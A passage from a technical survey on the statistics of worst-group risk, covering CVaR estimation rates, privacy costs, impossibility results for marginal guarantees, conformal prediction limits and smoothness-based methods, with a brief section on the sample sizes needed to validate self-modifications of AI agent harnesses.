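The worst-case risk over each of these sets has a formula like the one for CVaR, with the excess raised to the power $k^* = k/(k-1)$:

$$\mathcal{R}_k = \inf_\eta\left\{\eta + c_k\left(\mathbb{E}_P[(W-\eta)_+^{k^*}]\right)^{1/k^*}\right\}, \qquad c_k = \big(1+k(k-1)\rho\big)^{1/k}.$$

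For the radius above, $c_k$ equals $\alpha^{-1/k^*}$, so setting $k^*=1$ gives the CVaR formula. Extra data is needed because a higher power gives extreme losses more influence. Duchi and Namkoong prove that the best possible error shrinks like $n^{-1/\max(k^*,2)}$, apart from logarithmic factors.

| $k$ | $k^*$ | Rate | Data needed to halve the error | Worst-case error at $\alpha = 0.1$ when the average error is 1% |
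|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∞ (CVaR) | 1 | $n^{-1/2}$ | 4 times as much | 10% |
| 2 | 2 | $n^{-1/2}$ | 4 times as much | 31% |
| 1.5 | 3 | $n^{-1/3}$ | 8 times as much | 42% |
| 1.2 | 6 | $n^{-1/6}$ | 64 times as much | 53% |

The sets in the table all cover the same groups of size 0.1. A modeller who only wants to protect groups of that size gains nothing from a smaller $k$, which raises the bound and requires more data.

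Their upper bound concerns one fixed model with losses between 0 and $M$. For finite $k$ and $n \ge \max(k, 3)$, the worst-case risk computed on the sample differs from the true one by at most

$$10\,M\,c_k^2\; n^{-1/\max(k^*,2)}\,\max\left\{2, \frac{c_k}{c_k-1}\right\}\left(\frac{1}{k} + \sqrt{t + 2\log n}\right)$$

with a probability of at least $1-2e^{-t}$. This establishes the rate but is no use as a numerical guarantee. For $k=2$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, a million examples give a 95% bound of about $1.2M$, which is more than the whole range of the loss.

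The slow rates come from events so rare that the sample will probably miss them. Suppose that one model never fails, and that another has a loss of $M$ on one example in 400,000 and no loss otherwise. A sample of 100,000 examples has a 78% chance of containing no failure of the second model, in which case it looks exactly like a sample from the first. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the second model's CVaR is only 0.0025% of $M$, so confusing the two does little harm. Its worst-case risk is 0.47% of $M$ for $k=2$, 2.3% for $k=1.5$ and 8.5% for $k=1.2$. When the sample contains no failures, any estimator must give the same answer for both models, so at $k=1.2$ it is off by at least 4% of $M$ for one of them.

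Duchi and Namkoong turn this into a lower bound for every estimator. With the radius above and a large enough $n$, the expected error on the hardest distribution of losses in $\{0, M\}$ is at least

$$M\max\left\{\frac{1}{8k^*}\sqrt{\frac{1-\alpha}{8\alpha n}},\;\; \frac{c_k}{8}\left(\frac{1-\alpha^{k-1}}{2}\right)^{1/k}\left(\frac{1}{4n}\right)^{1/k^*}\right\}.$$

The square-root term comes from distinguishing two error rates close to $\alpha$, much as in the proof for CVaR. The term with the power $1/k^*$ comes from an event of probability $1/(4n)$ and dominates in large samples when $k^*$ is above 2.

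Choosing a model is no easier than estimating its risk. Duchi and Namkoong consider a learner who picks a number $\theta$ between $-M$ and $M$ and pays a loss of $\theta x$, where $x$ lies between −1 and 1. For any method, the expected excess risk over the best $\theta$ has a lower bound of the same form as the one for estimating risk, with slightly different constants. If the learner cannot tell from the sample how often a rare value of $x$ occurs, it cannot tell which $\theta$ is best.

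These are worst cases over all problems, and the hardest problem changes with the sample size, since its rare event has probability $1/(4n)$. But for one fixed problem, Duchi and Namkoong prove that the trained parameters approach the best ones at the usual rate of $n^{-1/2}$, with normally distributed errors, if the objective is smooth and curved enough around its minimum and the losses have enough finite moments. In the example, a sample of 40 million would contain about 100 failures, enough to estimate their frequency. However, nobody can tell from a smaller sample without failures whether such an event exists.

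### Choosing a model from the same sample

The more models one compares on a sample, the more likely it is that a bad one looks good by luck. Mansouri proves that for $m$ candidate models, the largest estimation error for CVaR is on average at most a constant times

$$M\sqrt{\frac{\log(2m)}{\alpha n}},$$

and that no learning method can have a better rate. The number of candidates matters little, as going from a thousand to a million models less than doubles the data required.

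The lower bound comes from embedding an ordinary learning problem in a worst-group problem. The ordinary problem can be any in which the learner wants a low average loss and losses are never negative. Its examples are mixed into a larger population in which a share $1-\alpha$ of the records are blanks, on which every model has zero loss. The worst share $\alpha$ of this population consists of the original examples, so each model's CVaR equals its average risk in the original problem. A sample of $n$ records contains about $\alpha n$ that are not blank, so a method that could minimize CVaR with fewer tail examples than this rate requires would also beat the known limits on ordinary learning.

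A model with $d$ adjustable parameters has infinitely many candidate versions. Duchi and Namkoong replace them with a finite grid so fine that every model has a close neighbour on it, which multiplies the error by roughly $\sqrt{d\log n}$. Their upper and lower bounds match in $n$ but not in $d$, so how the error must grow with $d$ remains open. The same grid argument applied to Mansouri's bound for finitely many models gives an error of order $\sqrt{d\log n/(\alpha n)}$ for CVaR.

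For convex losses, Mansouri also gives an upper bound whose non-private part does not grow with $d$, but it is of order $1/(\alpha\sqrt{n})$, while the lower bound is of order $1/\sqrt{\alpha n}$. At $\alpha = 0.01$ the two differ by a factor of 10, so the upper bound requires 100 times as much data for the same error. Mansouri derives it by treating the CVaR formula as an ordinary convex problem whose slopes can be $1/\alpha$ times as steep as those of the loss, without using the fact that examples below the threshold have no slope in $\theta$. Mansouri suggests that an analysis specific to CVaR could improve the bound. The grid argument gives a better bound when $d\log n$ is less than $1/\alpha$, so it is better only for small models.

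None of these bounds takes account of how well the chosen model fits. *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk* (2020) does, for a predictor that draws a model at random from a distribution learned from the data. Let $\hat C$ be the CVaR on the sample, computed after averaging each example's loss over the drawn models, and let $K$ measure how far the learned distribution has moved from one fixed in advance, plus a logarithmic term. The average CVaR of the drawn models then exceeds $\hat C$ by at most

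$$\sqrt{\frac{27\,\hat C K}{5\,\alpha n}} + \frac{27K}{5\,\alpha n}$$

and a small correction proportional to $\hat C$. An older type of bound has $\sqrt{K/(\alpha n)}$ instead. With 10,000 examples in the tail, $K=10$ and $\hat C = 0.01$, the newer bound adds about 0.013 and the older one about 0.032. The yes-or-no case explains the improvement. An error rate of $p = \alpha C$ has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{\alpha C/n}$ in a sample, so after division by $\alpha$ the joint value varies by $\sqrt{C/(\alpha n)}$, which is small when $C$ is small. If $\hat C$ is large, the newer bound is the looser one, because of its constants.

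According to *PAC-Bayesian Bounds on Constrained f-Entropic Risk Measures*, bounds based on grids, or on how well a class of models can fit random noise, are hard to use in practice, whereas engineers can compute a PAC-Bayesian bound and even train on it directly. For a large network that fits its training data almost perfectly, $\hat C$ is close to zero and the bound depends on $K$, which can be large.

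### Faster rates for choosing treatments

In some learning problems, the error shrinks faster than $n^{-1/2}$. One is *policy learning*, which uses past records of treatments and outcomes to decide whom to treat. Mistakes are most likely for people whose treatment effect is close to zero, and for them a wrong decision makes little difference. If such people are rare, with the share whose effect is within $s$ of zero at most proportional to $s^a$, ordinary policy learning can reach a rate of $n^{-(1+a)/(2+a)}$. This rate is $n^{-2/3}$ for $a=1$ and approaches $n^{-1}$ as $a$ grows.

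Mandal (2026), in *Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning with Observational Data*, proves the same rates for worst-case policy learning with the chi-square and Kullback–Leibler sets. Optimizing the worst case directly on the sample cannot achieve these rates, because its optimistic bias is of order $n^{-1/2}$. Mandal therefore estimates the thresholds on one part of the data and chooses the policy on another. For CVaR, Mandal proves only a rate of $n^{-1/2}$, with a factor of $1/\alpha$, and reports an inherent difficulty in improving it, so a fast rate remains open. The likely obstacle is that the proof needs the objective to curve strongly around the best threshold, while the CVaR objective is built from straight pieces and gets its curvature in $\eta$ only from the density of the losses at the threshold.

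Mandal's method also doesn't match its target, which is the worst case over groups defined by people's recorded characteristics. The method reweights individual scores that include each person's random outcome, so it estimates something closer to a joint value unless characteristics and treatment fully determine the outcome. The rates are therefore weak evidence about guarantees for groups defined by recorded characteristics alone, which have further drawbacks.

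### Losses without a maximum

Most of the bounds so far need a maximum loss $M$. Squared errors and financial or medical costs often have none. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* assumes only that $\mathbb{E}[\ell^{1+\lambda}] \le v$ for some $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, where a smaller $\lambda$ allows more extreme losses. For a class of models with complexity $d$, the CVaR of the trained model exceeds the best possible by an amount of order

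$$\frac{v^{1/(1+\lambda)}}{\alpha}\left(\frac{d\log n + \log(1/\delta)}{n}\right)^{\lambda/(1+\lambda)}$$

with a probability of at least $1-\delta$. The paper also gives a lower bound with the same dependence on $\alpha$ and $v$, and on $n$ up to logarithms. The rate is $n^{-1/2}$ at $\lambda = 1$, $n^{-1/3}$ at $\lambda = 1/2$ and $n^{-1/5}$ at $\lambda = 1/4$.

The amount of data needed now grows faster as $\alpha$ shrinks. With bounded losses, going from $\alpha = 0.1$ to $\alpha = 0.01$ at the same accuracy takes ten times as much data. Here it takes 100 times as much at $\lambda = 1$ and 1,000 times as much at $\lambda = 1/2$.

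A rare event again accounts for the rate. If a loss occurs with probability $1/n$, the assumption allows it to be as large as $(vn)^{1/(1+\lambda)}$. A sample misses it 37% of the time, yet it adds

$$\frac{(vn)^{1/(1+\lambda)}}{\alpha n} = \frac{v^{1/(1+\lambda)}}{\alpha}\,n^{-\lambda/(1+\lambda)}$$

to the CVaR. The difference from the bounded case is partly one of scale. Under the same assumption the CVaR itself can be as large as $(v/\alpha)^{1/(1+\lambda)}$, and relative to that maximum the error is $(\alpha n)^{-\lambda/(1+\lambda)}$. The number of tail examples determines the relative accuracy, as before, but the quantity to be estimated can grow as $\alpha$ shrinks.

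The paper's bound for a single model is wrong as printed, because it applies to the plain average of the largest losses and its stated confidence level is too high for that estimate. Take $\lambda = 1/2$ and a loss that occurs with probability $0.06/n$ and is as large as the assumption allows. About 5.8% of samples contain this loss, and in those the estimate is too high by at least 6.1 times $v^{2/3}/(\alpha n^{1/3})$. Under the printed bound, the error should exceed 3.1 times that amount in at most 5% of samples. The paper also proposes capping the losses at $(vn)^{1/(1+\lambda)}$ before averaging, which removes the problem because the same loss then raises the estimate by only about $v^{2/3}/(\alpha n^{1/3})$. The capped version is therefore the better choice for unbounded losses.

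The paper shows that if the examples form a time series whose dependence fades exponentially, the effective sample size falls from $n$ to about $n/\log n$, and that this loss is unavoidable.

### The extra cost of privacy

Differential privacy limits how much one person's record can influence what an algorithm publishes. An algorithm is $\varepsilon$-private if changing one record multiplies the probability of any output by at most $e^\varepsilon$, so a smaller $\varepsilon$ is stricter. This limit conflicts with worst-group estimation, where a few records determine the answer. Changing one loss from 0 to $M$ moves an average by $M/n$ but can move the sample CVaR by $M/(\alpha n)$.

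A simple private method adds random noise of size $M/(\varepsilon\alpha n)$ to the sample CVaR, enough to hide any single record. Mansouri proves that nothing better is possible, apart from constants. For $\varepsilon$ up to 1, the best private estimator has an error of order

$$M\min\left\{1,\; \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha n}} + \frac{1}{\varepsilon\alpha n}\right\}.$$

To prove the privacy part, Mansouri compares a model that never has a loss with one that has a loss of $M$ with probability $c/(\varepsilon n)$, for a small constant $c$. A typical sample from the second model contains at most a few times $c/\varepsilon$ nonzero losses. Changing that many records alters a private algorithm's output only slightly, so the algorithm gives similar answers for both models, although their joint values differ by $cM/(\varepsilon\alpha n)$. The best threshold is zero in both cases, so the error comes from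 the tail average itself, and a better private method for finding the threshold would not remove it.

Privacy is the larger part of the error when the tail has fewer than $1/\varepsilon^2$ examples. This is rare at $\varepsilon = 1$, but at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ it happens when the tail has fewer than 100 examples, which at $\alpha = 0.01$ means a sample of fewer than 10,000.

For learning, the privacy term is $\log(2m)/(\varepsilon\alpha n)$ with $m$ candidate models. With convex losses and $d$ parameters, it is about $\sqrt{d}/(\varepsilon\alpha n)$ up to logarithmic factors, so learning is possible only if $\varepsilon\alpha n$ is well above $\sqrt{d}$. For a model with a million parameters, $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.01$, private worst-group training would need well over 100,000 records. Deep networks do not have convex losses, so these results do not directly apply to them.

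### Checking an AI agent's updates

The same limits apply to the tail check that caps the CVaR of the change in expected reward per task when an AI agent rewrites its own harness. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* offers this check as an alternative to its main validation rule, which limits only the average change on tasks the agent used to do well. Estimating the CVaR to within $e$ with confidence $1-b$ takes on the order of $\log(2/b)/(\alpha e^2)$ tasks, $1/\alpha$ times as many as estimating the average change.

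The paper's experiment on DS-1000, a collection of data-science coding problems, used far fewer, with 48 validation tasks in each of four settings. It applied a rule based on average changes, and only 2 of 288 proposed modifications passed, although repeated runs on other tasks suggested that between 26% and 39% of the modifications met the target, depending on how the agent generated them. Validation data were therefore scarce even for judging averages, and a tail check at $\alpha = 0.1$ would rely on fewer than five of the 48 tasks.

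The sample sizes above also assume that the true change on each task is known, but engineers must estimate it from repeated runs. Random variation between runs then looks like change. Suppose an update does nothing, and both versions of the agent succeed half the time on every task. With three runs of each version per task, the two measured success rates differ by 0.31 on average. In the tenth of tasks with the largest measured changes, the average change is 0.77, and it would still be about 0.15 with 100 runs of each version.

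## Why the marginal guarantee needs assumptions

The joint value is straightforward to estimate because the sample contains the losses that go into it. The marginal value averages the highest conditional risks, which cannot be observed. Most inputs, such as a photograph or a patient's full record, occur once in a dataset, with a single label. If a classifier has a 5% chance of error at some input, the data show only a loss of 0 or 1 there. A loss of 1 may mean that the classifier always fails on such inputs, or that it rarely fails and this was one of the failures.

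Averaging over many inputs normally removes this kind of noise. Here, we would first have to pick out the inputs with the highest conditional risks, and we cannot identify them from the losses alone.

### Two populations that no sample can tell apart

Without further assumptions, no method can guarantee an upper limit on the marginal value that is lower than the joint value, however much data of the same kind it uses. The proof compares two populations whose samples look the same but whose marginal values are far apart. It applies whenever no single input has positive probability, as with continuous measurements.

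We can divide the inputs into $K$ cells of equal probability, with $K$ much larger than $n^2$. Ten independent features are enough for a sample of $n = 10{,}000$. Splitting each feature into ten equally likely intervals gives $10^{10}$ cells, which is 100 times $n^2$.

In population A, the classifier errs with probability $p$ at every input. Population B has the same inputs, but a biased coin toss makes each cell bad with probability $p$ and good otherwise. The classifier always errs in bad cells and never in good ones.

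The chance that any two of the $n$ examples share a cell is less than $n^2/(2K)$, or 0.5% in the example. When all the examples fall in different cells, in both populations their losses are $n$ independent draws, each equal to 1 with probability $p$. The probability of any event in the sample, averaged over the coin tosses, therefore differs by at most 0.5 percentage points between A and B.

In A, every group of inputs has an error rate of $p$, so the marginal value is $p$. In B, the classifier always errs on a share of the inputs that is almost exactly $p$, and a group can contain all of them, so the marginal value is $\min(1, p/\alpha)$. With $p = 0.05$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, the marginal value is 5% in A and 50% in B.

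Suppose a method computes an upper limit on the marginal value that is correct at least 95% of the time, whatever the population. In B, the limit must be at least 50% in at least 95% of samples. Samples from A look almost the same, so the limit must also be at least 50% in at least 94.5% of them, although no group in A has an error rate above 5%. In those samples the limit is no lower than the joint value, which is also 50%. Even an estimator without a guarantee must miss the marginal value by at least 22.5 points almost half the time in one of the two populations.

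The same construction works for other losses. In any population with continuous inputs and losses between 0 and $M$, we can draw the label at random once for each cell instead of once for each person. The samples still look the same, but the label is now a fixed function of the input, so the marginal and joint values of the new population are equal. Both are close to the joint value of the original population if $K$ is large. An assumption-free limit must therefore be about as high as the joint value in every population with continuous inputs, including those where the conditional risk varies smoothly.

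Extra unlabelled inputs do not help, because A and B have the same distribution of inputs. Checking an estimate of the conditional risk on held-out data doesn't help either. An estimate of 5% everywhere is exactly right in A but wrong in B, by 95 points in the bad cells and 5 points in the good ones. Yet its mean squared error against held-out losses is 0.0475 in both. The same limit applies to the debiased estimate of Li and colleagues, because its accuracy depends on how well one can estimate the conditional risk.

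Data can still reveal a badly served group. One can use half the sample to pick a group that appears to have high loss and has a share of at least $\alpha$, then measure its average loss on the other half. This gives a valid lower limit on the marginal value without any assumptions. But no sample can rule out the existence of a badly served group.

The marginal guarantee counts every set of inputs as a group, however irregular, so it includes B, whose billions of scattered cells nobody would recognise as a group. That is a fair objection to the definition. But ruling out B requires an assumption, for example that similar inputs have similar risks, and any limit below the joint value depends on that assumption.

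### The same limit for prediction intervals

Statisticians found a parallel result for *prediction intervals*, ranges that should contain a new label with a stated probability. If a doctor gives patients a 95% interval that says their blood pressure will fall by 10 to 15 points, it should be right for 95% of them. An interval that is right on average can still be wrong for everyone under 25. Barber, Candès and colleagues therefore asked for intervals that reach the stated probability in every group above a minimum size, in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019).

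Let $\beta$ be the permitted failure rate, and let $\hat C_n(x)$ be the interval that a method produces for input $x$ from $n$ examples. Take any distribution $P$ and any set of inputs $G$ with $P(G) \ge \alpha$. Whenever a new input $X_{n+1}$ falls in $G$, its interval must contain the new label with a probability of at least $1-\beta$. The theorem states that any method meeting this requirement satisfies, for every $P$ whose inputs have no point masses,

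$$\mathbb{E}\big[\text{length of } \hat C_n(X_{n+1})\big] \;\ge\; \inf_{c \in [0,1]} \left\{\frac{1-\beta}{1-c\beta}\; L_P(1-c\,\alpha\beta)\right\}.$$

Here $L_P(1-t)$ is the shortest average length that intervals can have while containing the label with probability at least $1-t$, even if their designer knows $P$ exactly.

The right side is roughly what a crude method achieves. If intervals fail for at most a share $\alpha\beta$ of the whole population, they fail for at most a share $\alpha\beta/\alpha = \beta$ of any group of size $\alpha$. This method corresponds to $c = 1$. Smaller values of $c$ correspond to using even wider intervals but sometimes, at random, returning an empty one.

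With normal noise of standard deviation 1 around a known prediction, an interval of length 3.92 contains the label 95% of the time at every input. For $\beta = 0.05$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, the theorem requires an average length of at least 5.61, the length of a 99.5% interval. The intervals must therefore be at least 43% longer on average, however much data there is.

The central step of the proof extends the guarantee from all groups of inputs to all groups of input-label pairs. Barber and colleagues take a set of pairs with probability at least $\alpha$, for example the patients whose blood pressure changed unusually much. They then draw a very long list of pairs from $P$ and treat the list as a population. A sample from the list almost never contains the same entry twice, so it looks like a sample from $P$. Every input occurs only once on the list, so the inputs alone identify the chosen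 patients, and the guarantee applies to them as a group. Intervals that cover the outcomes of the most extreme patients 95% of the time have to be wide.

Asking for 95% coverage at each single input is even less useful. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) prove in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* that, if the inputs have no point masses, any method with this property for all distributions must include every label at every input with probability at least 95%. The average interval length is then infinite. The proof adds a tiny probability $\varepsilon$ of one pair $(x, y)$ to the population. The label at $x$ is now always $y$, so the interval there must include $y$ at least 95% of the time. A sample of $n$ points contains this pair with probability at most $n\varepsilon$, which can be made arbitrarily small, so the interval must include $y$ almost as often in the original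 population.

Similar limits hold for summaries of the label. *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* (Barber, 2020) studies confidence intervals for the probability of a yes-or-no label at a given input, which is the conditional risk when the label records an error. These intervals have a minimum length that does not depend on the sample size. The minimum applies to every distribution without point masses, so a method cannot produce shorter intervals even when the true pattern is simple. *Distribution-Free Conditional Median Inference* (2021) finds that bounding the median label at an input is as hard as predicting a new label. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) reviews further limits, some of which hold even for weaker goals.

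### Inputs that repeat

The two-population argument fails when examples share inputs. Suppose there are a million equally likely inputs, about as many as the possible responses to a questionnaire with ten questions and four answers each. A sample of 10,000 covers at most 1% of them, but about 50 pairs of examples have the same input. In population B, where each input is its own cell, the two losses in a pair are always equal. In population A, they differ with probability $2p(1-p)$, or 9.5% at $p = 0.05$. The chance that none of the 50 pairs differs in A is about 0.7%, so the sample is almost certainly enough to tell the populations apart.

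Lee and Barber (2021), in *Distribution-free inference for regression*, work out how many repeats are enough. They construct confidence intervals for the average label at a new input, valid for every distribution of labels between 0 and 1. If $K$ inputs are equally likely, the average length must be at least of order

$$\min\left\{\frac{K^{1/4}}{n^{1/2}},\; 1\right\}.$$

The length can therefore shrink to zero only if $K$ is much smaller than $n^2$. With a million inputs, the ratio is 0.32 for 10,000 examples and 0.03 for a million examples. When the inputs have unequal probabilities, the relevant number is how many inputs it takes to cover most of the population, which can be far smaller than the number of possible combinations.

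Lee and Barber's method starts from a guess at the average label for each input, possibly from a neural network trained on other data. It uses the repeated inputs to measure how far the guess is from the truth overall, and widens the interval accordingly. The interval is valid for any guess but short only if the guess is good. Knowing the distribution of inputs exactly does not lower the minimum length. They also show that without a known maximum for the labels no useful interval exists, even when inputs repeat, because a very rare, very large value could shift the average by any amount.

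### What smoothness buys

Population B is impossible if the conditional risk is *Lipschitz*, meaning it changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance between inputs. Duchi and colleagues base their training method on this assumption. The assumption makes estimation possible, but the amount of data needed grows quickly with the number of features $d$.

A milder version of the two populations shows why. In both, the inputs are spread evenly over a cube with sides of length 1. In population A, the classifier errs with probability 1/2 everywhere. For population B, divide the cube into cells of side $h$. A coin toss for each cell decides whether the error probability rises from 1/2 at the cell's edges to $1/2 + Lh/2$ at its centre or falls to $1/2 - Lh/2$. The slope is $L$, which the assumption allows.

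The cells can now be large enough for examples to share them, so the argument has to allow for the evidence that neighbouring examples provide. Lee and Barber prove that for random bumps of height $\varepsilon$ in $K$ equally likely cells, the probability of any event in the sample changes by at most $2n\varepsilon^2/\sqrt{K}$. Their bumps have constant height, and tapering them towards the edges only makes detection harder. With $\varepsilon = Lh/2$ and $K = h^{-d}$, the limit is

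$$\frac{L^2}{2}\,n\,h^{(d+4)/2}.$$

This stays below a fixed constant if $h$ is a suitable multiple of $n^{-2/(d+4)}$. The worst group in B consists of inputs near the centres of the raised cells, so the marginal value exceeds 1/2 by a fixed fraction of $Lh$. In A it is exactly 1/2. No estimator can therefore have a worst-case error that shrinks faster than

$$n^{-2/(d+4)}.$$

Ingster's work on nonparametric testing from the 1980s gives the same rate for detecting that a Lipschitz function is not flat.

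With a million examples, ten features and $L = 5$, one can split each side of the cube into 13 parts. The marginal value at $\alpha = 0.1$ is then 50% in A and 54.3% in B, and in at least one of them any estimator is off by at least 2.1 points with probability at least 40%. That error may be tolerable, but at this rate halving it takes 128 times as much data.

The true rate is probably slower still. For a fixed threshold $\eta$, the CVaR formula contains the average excess of the conditional risk, which one can rewrite as

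$$\mathbb{E}[(\mu(X)-\eta)_+] = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathbb{E}[\mu(X)]-\eta\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\,|\mu(X)-\eta|.$$

The first term depends only on the average risk, which is easy to estimate. The second is the average distance between $\mu(x)$ and $\eta$, an $L_1$ norm. It is hard to estimate because the absolute value has a kink at zero, so noise in the estimate of $\mu(x)$ does not cancel out when $\mu(x)$ is close to $\eta$. Han, Jiao and Mukherjee (2017) note in *On Estimation of $L_r$-Norms in Gaussian White Noise Models* that the problem is much easier for functions that stay away from zero, which here means that few inputs have a conditional risk near the threshold.

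Lepski, Nemirovski and Spokoiny studied the $L_1$ norm in 1999 for functions of one variable observed with Gaussian noise, and left a logarithmic gap between their upper and lower bounds. Han and colleagues closed it for slightly larger classes of functions. For functions of smoothness $s$, the best possible error is of order

$$(n \log n)^{-s/(2s+1)}.$$

Lipschitz functions correspond to $s = 1$, which gives $n^{-1/3}$ apart from the logarithm. The bumps give only $n^{-2/5}$ for one feature, so they understate the difficulty of this closely related problem. *Testing composite hypotheses, Hermite polynomials and optimal estimation of a nonsmooth functional* (Cai and Low, 2011) explains why. To get a sharp bound on such quantities, the proof has to compare two families of functions, with the quantity of interest varying inside both, instead of comparing one flat function with a family of bumpy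 ones.

For more than one feature, there is an upper bound on the error. Lee and Barber cite the standard result that one can estimate a Lipschitz function of $d$ features with an error of order $n^{-1/(d+2)}$. An error in the estimated conditional risk changes its CVaR by at most $1/\alpha$ times the average error, so the marginal value can be estimated at the same rate. The best possible rate therefore lies between $n^{-2/(d+4)}$ and $n^{-1/(d+2)}$, and the one-variable theory suggests that it is close to the slower rate, $n^{-1/(d+2)}$.

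| Number of features $d$ | Data needed to halve the error, at $n^{-2/(d+4)}$ | Data needed to halve the error, at $n^{-1/(d+2)}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.7 times as much | 8 times as much |
| 2 | 8 times | 16 times |
| 5 | 23 times | 128 times |
| 10 | 128 times | 4,096 times |
| 20 | 4,096 times | 4.2 million times |

No published result appears to establish the rate for estimating the tail average of a conditional risk. According to *Minimax estimation of norms of a probability density* (2020), even the simpler problem of estimating norms from noisy observations of a function had been studied only for functions of one variable. Estimating the marginal value also involves an unknown threshold and, for classifiers, yes-or-no observations instead of observations with Gaussian noise.

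Economists and medical statisticians face the same kink when they estimate the benefit of treating only the people whom a treatment helps, because that benefit averages the positive part of each person's expected effect. *Inference on Optimal Policy Values and Other Irregular Functionals via Softmax Smoothing* (Whitehouse, Chen and colleagues, 2025) replaces the kink with a smooth curve, which makes it possible to construct confidence intervals. The method extends to other averages of a maximum, including the average excess over a fixed threshold. It still requires estimates of the underlying functions, which are harder to obtain when there are many features.

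The modeller also has to choose $L$. Lee and Barber point out that confidence intervals for a smooth function can be as short as possible only if the degree of smoothness is known. A modeller who assumes too small an $L$ will report a limit that is too low, and may be unable to tell from the data.

### Several labels for one input

If the engineers can collect $m$ independent labels for each of $n$ inputs, they can estimate each conditional risk directly. Duchi and colleagues analyse the obvious method, which averages the $m$ losses at each input and puts the averages into the CVaR formula. For one fixed model with losses between 0 and $M$, the error is at most

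$$C\,\frac{M}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{1+\log(1/\delta)}{\min\{m,n\}}}$$

with a probability of at least $1-\delta$, where $C$ is a fixed constant. The number of features does not appear, and neither does any smoothness assumption. One part of the error comes from sampling only $n$ inputs and the other from the noise left in each average of $m$ losses.

The second part makes the estimate too high. In population A, every input has an error rate of 5%, so the inputs with the worst observed averages are worst only by chance. The table gives the estimate at $\alpha = 0.1$ with so many inputs that only label noise matters.

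| Labels per input | Estimate in A (true value 5%) | Estimate in B (true value 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 20% | 50% |
| 100 | 9.1% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 6.2% | 50% |

With one label per input, the estimate is just the joint value. Two labels do not improve it, but they are enough for a different bound. If $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ are the losses from two independent labels for the same input, the variance of the conditional risk is

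$$\mathrm{Var}(\mu(X)) = \mathbb{E}[\ell_1\ell_2] - (\mathbb{E}[\ell])^2,$$

and a sample of pairs estimates both terms. The marginal value is at most the average risk plus $\sqrt{(1-\alpha)/\alpha}$ standard deviations of $\mu(X)$, by the inequality from the example of ten losses. In A the standard deviation is zero, so with enough pairs the bound falls to 5%. With 10,000 inputs and a 95% margin for sampling error, it is typically about 14%, against a joint value of 50%. In B it is 70%, so the joint value is the better bound there.

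Repeated labels are realistic for pictures or sentences, since several people can annotate the same one. Duchi and colleagues call repeated labeling a gold standard that is often out of reach, because many inputs describe a unique event or person. A bank can't lend to the same applicant a hundred times under identical conditions to see how often the applicant defaults.

### Limiting which groups count

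The remaining option is to protect fewer groups. If the modeller fixes a list of groups that divide the inputs, such as age bands, each group contains many examples and its average loss is easy to estimate. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that prediction intervals can then have the promised coverage in every group for any distribution. The method sets each group's interval width using only that group's past errors.

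Barber and colleagues extend this to large collections of overlapping groups. For each input, their method finds the interval width needed in every large enough group that contains the input, and uses the largest. Its coverage guarantee holds for any collection, but the intervals may be too wide to be useful.

The width of the intervals depends on the collection's *VC dimension*, the size of the largest set of points for which every subset is picked out exactly by some group in the collection. For balls, or for regions on one side of a flat boundary, it is $d+1$. If the VC dimension is below a constant times $\alpha n/\log^2 n$, the intervals are nearly as short as intervals of the same kind built with knowledge of $P$. If the VC dimension is at least $2n+2$, in a slightly stricter sense of the term, the lower bound for unrestricted groups applies. That result covers methods whose guarantee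 also holds for data that are exchangeable (equally likely in any order) but not independent. Searching a rich collection for the widest interval may also take too long.

Losses behave similarly. For a collection with VC dimension $v$, standard theory bounds the error in estimating the average loss of every group of size at least $\alpha$ simultaneously by about $\sqrt{v/(\alpha n)}$, up to logarithmic factors. This rate depends on $d$ only through $v$, which usually grows with $d$. With a simple collection and a large sample, the highest average error among the groups is close to 5% in both population A and population B, because no simple region has a much higher proportion of bad cells than the population as a whole. The guarantee therefore also holds in B, but it does not cover the people in the bad cells, for whom every prediction is wrong.

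The structured groups of Kearns and colleagues, defined by simple rules on protected attributes, are one example of this approach. Another is *multi-accuracy*, which grew out of work by Hébert-Johnson and colleagues in 2018 on predictions that are unbiased for many subgroups. Kern, Kim and Zhou (2024), in *Multi-Accurate CATE is Robust to Unknown Covariate Shifts*, use it to predict how much a treatment helps each patient when the model will be used at hospitals with a different mix of patients. The modeller chooses a class of weighting functions $h$ and corrects the predictor until its average error, weighted by any $h$ in the class, is close to zero. If some $h$ in the class describes how the new hospital's mix differs from the old one, the predictions will be nearly unbiased there too. In simulations and in a partly simulated study based on real patients, this reduced bias and mean squared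 error under such changes.

Low bias is a weaker property than low loss. A predictor that is 10 points too high for half of a group and 10 points too low for the other half has no bias in that group. Multi-accuracy becomes a limit on loss if the predicted quantity is the loss itself. Let $\hat\mu(x)$ be an estimate of the conditional risk whose average error, weighted by any density ratio in the class, is at most $e$. For any group $Q$ of size at least $\alpha$ whose density ratio is in the class,

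$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_Q[\hat\mu(X)] + e \;\le\; \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\hat\mu(X)) + e.$$

The limit holds for every group in the class even if the estimate $\hat\mu$ is wrong at individual inputs, as a constant estimate of 5% is in population B.

Choosing the class brings back part of the problem the marginal guarantee was meant to avoid, because someone has to anticipate what kind of group the model might perform badly on. For Waterbirds, groups defined by a picture's average brightness would be easy to check, but possibly none of them would resemble land birds in front of water.

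## Training under a smoothness assumption

If similar inputs have similar risks, a model's losses on nearby examples help to estimate its risk at each input, called the conditional risk. Duchi and colleagues (*Operations Research*, 2023) built a training method on this assumption. The method looks for the weighting of inputs that gives the highest average loss, among weightings that change gradually from one input to the next. It doesn't estimate the conditional risk.

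### Weights in place of conditional risks

The CVaR formula for the marginal value contains the average excess $\mathbb{E}[(\mu(X)-\eta)_+]$, which depends on the unknown conditional risk. Take any function $h$ that gives each input a weight between 0 and 1. Since the weight is the same for every label at that input,

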